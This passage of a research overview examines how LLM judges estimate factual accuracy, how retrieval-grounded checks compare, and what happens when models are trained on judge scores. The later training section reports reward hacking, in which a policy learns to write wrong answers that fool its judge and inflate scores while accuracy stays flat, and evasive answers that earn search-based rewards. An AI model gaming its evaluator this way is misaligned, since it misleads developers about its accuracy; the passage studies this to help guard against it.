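The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include judge 1, and dividing by the equation for the pair that doesn't, leaves only x₁²:

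x₁ = √((2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1))

For example, if judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%, then x₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. The developer also has to assume the judges do better than chance, because judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would have the same agreement rates.

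Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) proved in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that methods of this general kind converge on the right accuracies if the classifiers' errors are independent. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical constraints, such as the rule that one thing can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. Their estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy on four real datasets.

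Language models often break the first condition. If three judges are each 75% accurate and err independently, any two of them will agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of claims, and the method correctly reports 75%. If shared errors raise that agreement to 80%, the method takes the square root of 2 × 0.8 − 1, which is 0.77, and reports an accuracy of about 89%. The judges are still 75% accurate, but the method treats their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

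Agreement can't separate accuracy from shared error, because both raise it. For two judges with the same accuracy a and correlation r, the agreement is:

A = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − r)

All three of these panels would agree on 80% of claims:

| True accuracy of each judge | Correlation of errors | Accuracy that the method reports |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0 | 89% |
| 75% | 0.47 | 89% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 89% |

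Liu measured a correlation of 0.47 between models of different families. The judges in the last row are no more accurate than a coin flip, but they mostly make the same guesses. Three copies of one model that always gave the same verdict would receive an estimate of 100%, as would a model that grades its own answers.

The condition about true and false claims also matters, and closed-book judges often fail it because they lean towards "correct". Suppose half the claims are true, and each of three judges passes every true claim and half of the false ones, choosing the false ones independently. Each judge is 75% accurate. Any two judges agree on all the true claims and half of the false ones, so they agree 75% of the time, and the method estimates their accuracy at 85%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) similarly objects that earlier work on agreement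 rates reduced the pattern of verdicts to a single number and so lost the difference between a judge's two error rates.

More elaborate methods estimate the two error rates separately, but they usually assume that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Kohli tried the best-known method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. On the main set of sentence pairs, it chose the right answer 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote. On another set, it was right 89.5% of the time, against 88.7% for the vote.

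### Independent witnesses

Philosophers have asked the same question about human witnesses. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann write that coherence, or how well a set of reports fits together, raises confidence in the reports when their sources are both independent and partially reliable.

Independent witnesses don't give unrelated reports, since two good witnesses will usually agree. They are independent if, once we know whether a claim is true, one report tells us nothing more about what the other will be. Two people who watched an accident from different windows may meet this condition, but two people who read about it in the same newspaper don't. For independent witnesses, likelihood ratios multiply. If each report has a ratio of L, then:

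odds after n agreeing reports = odds before × Lⁿ

When a judge that is 75% accurate on both true and false claims rates a claim true, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. If the claim starts at even odds and two such judges with independent errors both rate it true, the probability rises to 90%. With the shared errors in the example above, both judges are right on 65% of claims and both wrong on 15%, so their agreement multiplies the odds by only 4.3 and the probability rises to 81%. The second judge multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead of 3.

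Partial reliability matters because agreement can't create evidence when the individual reports provide none. If L is 1, Lⁿ is also 1, however many witnesses agree. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, discusses more general results by Michael Huemer, Erik Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann, known as the impossibility theorems. They show that, under certain conditions, coherence can't raise the probability of a claim unless each report already supports it separately. For example, if ten judges have never encountered a footballer's date of birth and pass any date that sounds plausible, their agreement doesn't make a plausible date more likely to be correct.

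Agreement between two models may be better evidence about the models than about the claim. *Coherence and Reliability*, a philosophy thesis from Lund University, argues that coherence is connected to the reliability of the witnesses and not directly to truth. Suppose a developer asks two models for the composer's birthday, and neither sees the other's reply. If both were guessing evenly among 365 dates, they would match once in 365 attempts on average. If both say 14 May, the developer can be fairly sure that they aren't guessing independently, but not that the date is right.

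A developer learns more by asking a second model the original question than by asking it to approve the first model's answer, because a judge that replies "true" to "She was born on 14 May" might accept any plausible date. But a second answer doesn't help if both models learned the wrong date from the same website. Developers usually can't trace where two models learned a date, so they have to test the models on claims with known answers to find out how often they share errors. Kim and colleagues advise doing this separately for each pair of policy and judge.

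## How do these scores compare with checks against retrieved evidence?

Retrieval-grounded checks are the obvious standard for testing closed-book scores because they use outside information. A parish register, for example, can correct a wrong birth date that two models share. But these checks also make mistakes, and they tend to reject true claims, whereas closed-book judges tend to accept false ones. Retrieval-grounded checks may also be less independent than they look, because a language model still reads the search results and may rely on its memory instead.

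### From Wikipedia to web search

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that many later checks follow. Their program takes four steps:

1. Split: a language model breaks an answer into atomic claims. A short biography yields about 26 to 41 of them.
2. Search: a retrieval program finds passages in Wikipedia that bear on each claim.
3. Compare: a judge reads the passages and the claim, and answers true or false.
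4. Aggregate: the program computes the share of claims that the source supports.

For an answer y, the last step is:

f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the requests it answers. Requests it declines don't count, so declining to write about obscure people can raise its score.

The researchers first had freelancers do this work by hand on biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, at a cost of $4 per biography. They then automated it and also tried a closed-book version, which skipped the search and gave the judge only the claim. The table gives the share of claims each grader accepted. Of the three systems, only PerplexityAI could search the web while writing.

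| Grader | InstructGPT's claims | ChatGPT's claims | PerplexityAI's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using Wikipedia | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT, closed-book | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA 7B, closed-book | 49.6% | 50.5% | 36.8% |
| LLaMA 7B with passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |

Without retrieved passages, ChatGPT accepted 90% of its own claims, 32 percentage points more than the human graders did. It also ranked the three systems incorrectly, with the most accurate one last. Adding the passages removed most of the excess and corrected the ranking.

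LLaMA's closed-book scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT are within 8 points of the human figures, but judging each claim by coin flip would come equally close, since it would accept 50% of any system's claims.

These models date from 2022 and 2023. A year later, Wei and colleagues at Google replaced Wikipedia with web search in the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original version used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google results. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which adapted the system, describes how a model writes search queries for each claim, reasons over the results in several stages, and labels the claim supported, unsupported or irrelevant.

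The wider search improves agreement with human graders. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared the two systems on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access graded each claim, and their majority verdict was the standard. SAFE agreed with it on 84.5% of claims and FActScore on 70.0%, a gap the researchers attribute mainly to FActScore's limited coverage. But running more searches per claim does not always help. SAFE runs five, many of which return the same pages, and the researchers' own system agreed with people more often with only one.

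Some errors arise when claims are extracted from an answer, before any search. For *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from longer answers and found that 12.7% were incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, as when "The drug is safe for adults" becomes "The drug is safe". The search then tests a claim the answer never made. A closed-book judge given the same claims has the same problem, so comparing the two methods can't reveal these errors.

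### Who is right when a search-based check says no

VeriScore is a more recent pipeline of the same kind. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of claims, which shows how often the evidence leaves room for doubt. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

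VeriScore is nearly always right when it accepts a claim, but about a third of its rejections are mistakes. If it accepts 80 of 100 claims, about 78 of those are well supported, and so are about 7 of the 20 it rejects. The true share of supported claims is then about 85%, not 80%. A closed-book judge usually errs the other way, by accepting plausible falsehoods. So when a closed-book judge accepts a claim that the search-based check rejects, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right.

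The choice of source can matter as much as the choice of judge. In the same study, the researchers checked claims from biographies a second time, using only the subject's Wikipedia article. Passages from the article supported two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Although the claims were the same, the share accepted fell by about 20 percentage points for methods that produce long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

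### The same claims with and without search

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the recent comparisons. The researchers gave 15 models about 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Each model's score is the average of its F1 scores for the six labels, and a perfect score is 1.

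Without retrieved evidence, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and versions trained to reason scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but two Gemini 2.0 models scored lower with search and almost never cited a page. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when it was given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles instead of web search.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds, since each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among those supplied at least 96% of the time, so the model mostly had to find the verdict and copy it. Web search had a milder form of the same problem, because GPT-4o cited PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its checks.

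The low scores from memory also understate what the models knew. One claim was that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland. PolitiFact rated it "False", so a model that answered "Pants on Fire" would have been marked wrong, even though both ratings mean the claim is untrue. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when the only options were true and false. Their experiment is good evidence that search helps a model reproduce fact-checkers' verdicts, but weaker evidence about how often a model answering from memory gets plain matters of fact wrong. The models they tested also date from 2024 and early 2025.

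Other comparisons suggest that search helps most where the model's memory is weak. In tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, search raised Phi-4-mini's ranking score from 63 to 78 out of 100 on trivia about obscure people and from 51 to 73 on multilingual claims, but made no real difference on simple sentences about cities, where the score was already 96. *SAGE* (2025) reports that search also eliminated GPT-3.5's overestimate of its own accuracy on a set of short questions, which it had put at 81% when judging without evidence.

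Retrieved text does not always improve accuracy. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models can verify or refute many claims from memory alone, and that their accuracy with supplied documents depends on the documents' length and where the relevant passage appears.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by three researchers at the company Hosho, isolates the effect of evidence most cleanly because it changes only the material supplied and keeps the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the answers the same. In its question-answering test, balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 without evidence to 0.852 with a relevant passage and 0.919 with the reference answer. The share of false answers caught is a fairer comparison of the last two, and it was 85% with the passage and 88% with the reference answer.

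The closed-book judge in this experiment was too harsh, rejecting 54% of the correct answers. When the researchers hid the question as well and showed only the answer, it rejected 20%, and its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. They suspect that seeing the question leads the judge to form its own answer and then reject anything different, as a hidden solver would on questions it gets wrong. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the explanation is uncertain, but the result suggests that the usual lean towards "correct" depends on how the developer sets up the task.

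### Supported is not the same as true

A claim is faithful to a source if the source supports it, and true if it matches the facts. A check against retrieved evidence measures faithfulness directly, but it measures truth only to the extent that the source is accurate and complete. If a website gives 14 May as a composer's birthday, then "She was born on 14 May" is faithful to the website even if she was born in March.

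Min and colleagues build this limit into their definition, which counts the claims that a chosen source supports, whether or not they are true. They also examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that human graders had marked as unsupported. Only 13 contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Another 7 were judged unsupported based on the whole page, often because it didn't cover the matter. One of these claims, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, may well be true. In another case, Wikipedia contradicted itself.

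This distinction also affects how to read comparisons between judges that see the retrieved evidence and judges that do not. In one example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. The same judge caught the error when it also saw the passages. Knowledge of building costs could not have revealed this error, because the reply misstated what the passages contained.

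Many of the study's other results are of this kind. On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Without the document, the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did barely better than the cheapest. This is strong evidence that a better model can't replace a missing source in a test of faithfulness. A better model's wider knowledge should help more in a test of truth, as GPT-4.1's lead over small models suggests.

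### When a model revises on the judge's advice

Wrong verdicts do more damage when a model acts on them. In the Hosho study, Llama 3.1 8B answered factual questions, a judge reviewed the answers, and Llama revised them once in response to the judge's complaints. A program then compared the revised answers with an answer key. About 77% of Llama's initial answers were correct.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, closed-book feedback lowered this share by 3.7 percentage points. Feedback from the same judge after it had read the relevant passage raised the share by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The contrast was much larger with Claude Haiku 4.5, where closed-book feedback lowered the share by 7.3 points and feedback with the passage raised it by 15.7. The gap persisted in two repeats of the experiment.

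In a control run, Llama was told to revise its answers without any feedback, and it lost 3.0 points. Gemini's closed-book advice was therefore neither better nor clearly worse than no advice. Part of the loss comes from asking a model to reconsider answers that were already right.

The researchers found a larger loss on a test of instruction-following, in which the uninformed judge saw the response but not the instructions. Over three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements that the responses met fell from 85% to 68%. In a larger one-round version, the revised responses failed 331 requirements that the originals had met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of these, and the other 146 failed because of edits aimed at something else. A closed-book fact-checker at least has its own knowledge to draw on, so this result doesn't show that it would do as much damage. But a false complaint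 about a fact can also spoil a correct answer, either by prompting a change to that fact or by prompting an edit that introduces an error elsewhere.

### Does the judge follow the evidence?

A search corrects a judge's false belief only if the judge accepts what the search finds. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 13 judges substitute reference answers that contradicted what the judges believed. The judges were told to grade each answer against the reference, so a judge that followed instructions should have done equally well with the original reference and the substitute. The table shows results for four judges on science questions, where each substitute was drawn at random from answers of the same general type in the dataset.

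| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with a random substitute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

For each substitute reference, the judge graded one answer that matched it and one that matched the original. A judge that ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge would get both wrong and score 0%. One that rejected every answer would score 50%, close to GPT-4o's result. Lee and colleagues found the steepest drop on answers that matched the substitute. The judges rejected statements that contradicted their own knowledge, even when the reference they were given supported those statements.

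When the researchers chose a substitute that agreed with a judge's own mistaken belief, accuracy hardly changed. The judges could follow a wrong reference when they agreed with it, so confusion about the unusual task does not by itself explain their errors.

Some of the substitutes were absurd, such as an unrelated person's name in place of a famous goalkeeper's, and a search engine would rarely return them. With more plausible substitutes on the science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed in either case. Size doesn't explain its advantage, since larger models in the older families did no better than smaller ones. Worked examples, more detailed instructions and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem, although the version of Qwen3 30B trained to reason did far better than the ordinary version, which scored 49.3%.

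A second test removes the evidence instead of changing it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and a document, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, up to four times. A model that relies on the document should switch to "not enough information" once its evidence is gone.

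On claims about Wikipedia subjects, GPT-4o mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth. Llama 3.1 8B kept 56% and 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% and 2%. Deng and colleagues conclude that unmodified models rely more on memorized information than on the evidence.

That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. The researchers acknowledge that a document often states the same fact more than once, so a judge can still have good evidence after the sentences it cited are deleted. On scientific claims, GPT-4o mini kept 37% of its accuracy after one deletion but 1% after four. If it had been relying on memory, further deletions should have made little difference. The results for Llama and GPT-4o mini on Wikipedia subjects, where the models' own knowledge is strong, are better evidence of reliance on memory.

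Training can change this behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning on claims and evidence raised Llama's accuracy on the Wikipedia claims to 96%, but the model kept 89% of that accuracy when the evidence was removed, probably because "not enough information" was never the correct answer in the training examples. The researchers also trained a version on pairs of documents with and without the evidence. It was almost as accurate (95.7%) and kept only about 1% of that accuracy without the evidence. On climate claims, however, it scored 75%, compared with 84% for ordinary fine-tuning.

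### Stubborn and gullible judges

Ignoring evidence hurts a judge whose verdict is wrong, but it helps when the evidence is false. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measured both cases with a test called PAVE. They asked seven models about each claim repeatedly without evidence and treated a verdict as confident if it never changed. They then showed each model true evidence if its verdict had been wrong and false evidence if its verdict had been right. The claims came from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes and from a collection of numerical claims.

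| Judge | Confidently wrong, then corrected by true evidence | Confidently right, then misled by false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 60% |

For these confident verdicts, only DeepSeek-V3 changed its verdict clearly more often in response to true evidence than to false evidence. GPT-4o mini was more than twice as likely to change a correct verdict as a wrong one. A judge's accuracy without evidence did not predict how it responded to evidence. Without evidence, Qwen3 32B was right about 88% of the claims, the most of the seven judges, and DeepSeek-V3 was right about 64%. False evidence cut both to 45%.

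The low correction rates may be partly due to the evidence itself, because what satisfied a professional fact-checker doesn't always settle a claim for another reader. The judges also all date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's results in the reference test suggest that the strongest models have since become better at following what they read. In the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model handled the two situations much better than the 8-billion-parameter model.

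PAVE also includes claims about events after the models' training. When Llama 3 8B had been confident in a wrong verdict, it changed that verdict 95% of the time after it was given the evidence, compared with 24% for Phi-4. Sun and colleagues call Llama receptive to new information. But every claim in this part of the test was true, so a judge that answered "true" whenever it was given a document would also do well. Llama may well have done this, since it also readily accepts false evidence.

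These results put a ceiling on what a search can repair:

share of firm errors corrected = P(search finds decisive evidence) × P(judge accepts it)

If a search finds a decisive page for 80% of the claims about which DeepSeek-V3 is firmly wrong, and the model accepts the evidence 41% of the time, the check corrects about 33% of those errors. The rest remain, now with a list of sources attached. If a developer tests closed-book scores against such a check and uses the same model to read the search results, the two methods will agree on the remaining errors, so the comparison won't reveal them.

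### Missing, irrelevant and machine-written results

Searches often find nothing on a minor composer's birthday. A judge that rejects claims for lack of evidence will reject true ones, but accepting them by default would let false ones through.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied cases where missing information makes an answer look correct. The judges had to catch answers that cited an outdated internet standard. Each judge saw the dates and abstracts of both the old document and its replacement, which was usually enough for the stronger judges to work out that the old one had been replaced. The researchers then added a line from an official-looking record that was missing 24 of the replacements and so listed those old documents as still in force.

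| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

All four judges did worse with more information. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was accurate, did not fix the problem. When warned that the record was incomplete, the three commercial models again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but they also raised false alarms again.

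These judges followed a faulty record, while those tested by Lee and colleagues rejected faulty references, plausibly because models have firm beliefs about school science but few about which internet standard replaced which. If so, a judge will rely most on search results in the subjects where it is least able to detect their errors.

Irrelevant results cause a different kind of error. When the Hosho researchers gave a judge a document that belonged to another question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no document and 7.5 with the right one. Mixing the right document with up to ten irrelevant ones lowered the share of errors it caught by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A search that returns the right page among many irrelevant ones is therefore far better than one that returns only a plausible wrong page.

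Search results written by a language model are a more serious threat to independence. PAVE gives an idea of the danger, because GPT-4o generated its false evidence. That evidence led Llama 3 8B to abandon 70% of its confident correct verdicts, and even the most resistant judges abandoned 28%. Such text is already common in some places. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* cites an estimate that, within a year of ChatGPT's release, language models had altered 17.5% of the sentences in computer-science abstracts.

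Suppose a model wrongly states that a composer was born on 14 May, someone publishes its answer, and a search engine later returns that page. A check against the page will pass the claim, although the only evidence for it is the model's original mistake. This is like Wittgenstein's example of buying a second copy of the morning paper to confirm the first, except that here the reader doesn't know that the claim and the evidence have the same source.

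A developer can reduce this risk by searching only sources with a known origin, such as official registers or archives that predate language models. But this narrower search will find no support for many true claims, as happened when the biography claims were checked against a single Wikipedia article.

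## What happens when a model is trained on such scores?

When the score is used as a reward in training, the policy writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This moves the policy towards whatever claims the judge accepts, including false ones.

Suppose a policy makes 100 claims, 60 of them true, and the judge passes every true claim and 30% of the false ones. The judge then passes 60 + 12 claims, so the score is 72%. Training can raise this score by making the policy more accurate. For example, if the policy stops making the 28 claims that the judge rejects, 60 of the remaining 72 are true, and accuracy rises to 83%. But the policy may instead keep making 40 false claims and switch to a kind that the judge passes 90% of the time. The judge then passes 60 + 36 claims, so the score rises to 96% while accuracy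 stays at 60%.

Testing the judge before training would not have protected the developer. A developer who knew that the judge passed 30% of false claims could have corrected the first score from 72% to the true accuracy of 60%, since (0.72 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.60. After training, the same correction gives a misleading 94%, even though the judge has not changed, because the 30% rate was measured on false claims that the policy no longer makes.

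In general, if a policy's accuracy is a, and the judge passes a share f of false claims and rejects a share m of true ones, then:

inflation = (1 − a) × f − a × m ≤ 1 − a

A policy that is right 60% of the time can be overrated by at most 40 percentage points, and one that is right 95% of the time by at most 5. The danger is therefore greatest on subjects where the policy is least accurate.

### Training a model to convince itself

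Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose numerical answers a program can check. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It had to answer in a fixed format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 21%. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
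2. The same model judged each answer. It saw the question, the answer and the working, but no answer key.
3. A program paired answers that the judge had accepted with answers to the same question that it had rejected.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, made the accepted answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 new problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou graded the new answers with the original, untrained judge, it also accepted far more of the wrong ones, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. The policy had learned to write errors that looked right, and these were on average shorter and tidier than its old ones. In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the key, the gap between judged and true accuracy didn't grow,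 so the cause was the judge's reward and not the training method.

The wrong answers also convinced models that had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |

Training doesn't always inflate the pass rate. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose well above accuracy in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. Inflation can also occur without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one the judge rated highest. The gap between judged and true success grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Revising answers on a judge's feedback can also make them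 less accurate, as happened in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* when the judge did not have the source.

The study's only factual test was TruthfulQA, and training did not inflate the score on it. The policy was already truthful 89% of the time on that test, so inflation could not have exceeded 11 points. Nobody has run the same experiment on facts the policy mostly gets wrong, where the formula allows the most inflation.

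### Making the judge answer first

When told to recompute the answer before scoring, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write its own answer after "My answer:" before comparing, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. Zhou concludes that a judge shown an answer drifts towards it, even when told to work independently.

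The remedy also worked as a reward. In three training runs, the judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented score inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

Extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048. More importantly, the judge in the main experiment could solve 93% of the problems when it tried, although the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved only 21%. A judge that answers independently and accepts only a match is a hidden solver, so its own accuracy limits its mistakes:

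share of wrong answers passed ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on those questions

The limit is 7% for a judge that is right 93% of the time, and 80% for one that knows a fifth of the composers' birthdays it has to grade. In Zhou's coding test, committing to an answer first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own programs were wrong.

On factual questions, a policy trained on this reward scores highest by giving the judge's own answers, right or wrong. If it always does so, it scores 100% but is only as accurate as the judge. When the policy and the judge are the same model and both give 14 May as a composer's date of birth, having the judge write the date before grading does not change the grade.

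### Gains from a model's own confidence

Two earlier studies reported that training a model on its own confidence made it more accurate, and both checked the result against outside sources. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had GPT-3.5 split biographies and medical answers into claims and turn each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?". Llama 1 7B answered each question 20 times, and the claim's truth score was the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The researchers then used pairs of responses with different average scores as training data for DPO.

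This score doesn't depend on whether the most common reply agrees with the claim. A biography that called Yo-Yo Ma a flautist would score 0.95 on that point if the model answered "cello" 19 times out of 20. The reward therefore encourages the policy to write about things on which the model gives consistent answers, which is useful but doesn't check what the policy wrote.

For comparison, the researchers trained another version on FActScore's Wikipedia checks. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B, also measured by FActScore.

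| Reward | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography | Accuracy, biographies | Accuracy, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Model's own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |

Training with the confidence reward removed more than half of the errors in the model's biographies, but also slightly reduced the number of correct facts. Training on Wikipedia checks reduced errors and added correct facts. People checked only the Wikipedia-trained version, built on Llama 1, and judged its biographies 84.6% accurate, compared with 92.1% under FActScore. FActScore had exceeded human ratings by about as much before training, so the model had probably not learned to exploit it.

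In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) used P(True) as the reward. They too measured biographies with FActScore. Training on plain P(True) raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 40.5% to 42.7%, and Llama 1's from 30.7% to 31.3%. The best results, 46.5% and 38.3%, came from a judge first tuned on the model's answers to about 82,000 questions, labelled by comparison with known answers. Most of the method's benefit for biographies therefore depended on those labels, although the researchers describe it as needing no external knowledge.

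When the same researchers reran the method of Tian and colleagues, it raised Llama 2's accuracy by only about 2 points. They suggest this may be because they used far fewer training prompts. So the evidence in favour comes from small models from 2023, and the size of the gain is uncertain. Both studies also collected their training pairs once, from the original model. A model that keeps generating new answers during training has more chances to produce wrong ones that the judge scores highly.

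### How training brings out knowledge without adding any

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to closing a gap between what a model "knows" and what it "tells". A model sometimes answers a question wrongly on one attempt and correctly on another, and it can hold facts that it seldom outputs. Rewarding the model based on its own judgments can make it use such knowledge more consistently.

The mathematics is fairly simple. Most training methods subtract a penalty when the policy strays from its starting point, with a strength β. The policy that best balances reward r against this penalty gives each answer y the probability:

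P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose the reward is 1 for the model's most common answer and 0 for any other, and β is 0.5. Each round of training multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e², or about 7.4. Suppose the model starts by giving 14 May a probability of 40% and the correct date, 14 March, 35%. One round raises 14 May to 83% and a second raises it to 97%, while the correct date falls to 10% and then below 2%. If 14 March had started slightly ahead, the same training would have corrected the error.

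Training on such scores can raise a model's average accuracy without teaching it any new facts. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, the model's most frequent answer is right, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, its most frequent answer is wrong, and it gives the right answer 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 36% + 12%, or 48%. If training makes it always give its most frequent answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but it now gets the other 40 questions wrong every time.

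In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found this sharpening with a wide range of rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. They used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. With every method, performance rose at first and later fell, and how soon it fell depended more on the model's initial beliefs than on details of the training. The rewards helped when the model's confidence matched its correctness and failed badly when it didn't. Training on small, specialised sets of questions avoided the fall in performance.

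Other recent results fit this pattern. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found that a model's confidence separated right from wrong mathematical solutions better than several other scores that need no extra training, but that result tests confidence only as a measurement. When *ConsistRM* (2026) used token-level confidence as a training reward, the model moved towards confident but wrong tokens and its outputs became more alike. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) first trained a model for correct answers, then rewarded it only for stating its confidence accurately. The model learned to reply that it needed more context, with a stated confidence of 0.003. That confidence is well calibrated, since such a reply is almost never a correct answer, but the reply is useless.

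A reward can also come from a model's activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 12B to recognise false claims and to grade the model's attempts to retract or correct them. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, so the probes approximated an outside check, at about a ninetieth of Gemini's cost per graded correction. The probes read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained, so the model being trained could not raise its reward by altering its own activations.

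The full system made the model 58% less likely to state falsehoods. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors to begin with, 13 came from corrections that fixed an error, and 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely. The same monitoring and inserted corrections made the untrained model about 31% less likely to state falsehoods, so a large part of the benefit doesn't require training on the reward.

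### Rewards based on search

If the reward depends on retrieved documents, the policy can't earn it just by agreeing with the judge's beliefs, but it can still earn it with unhelpful answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, started from the search-based VeriScore. In an early experiment, they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?". It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

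To discourage this, their reward has three parts. For an answer with T claims, of which the search supports F, it is:

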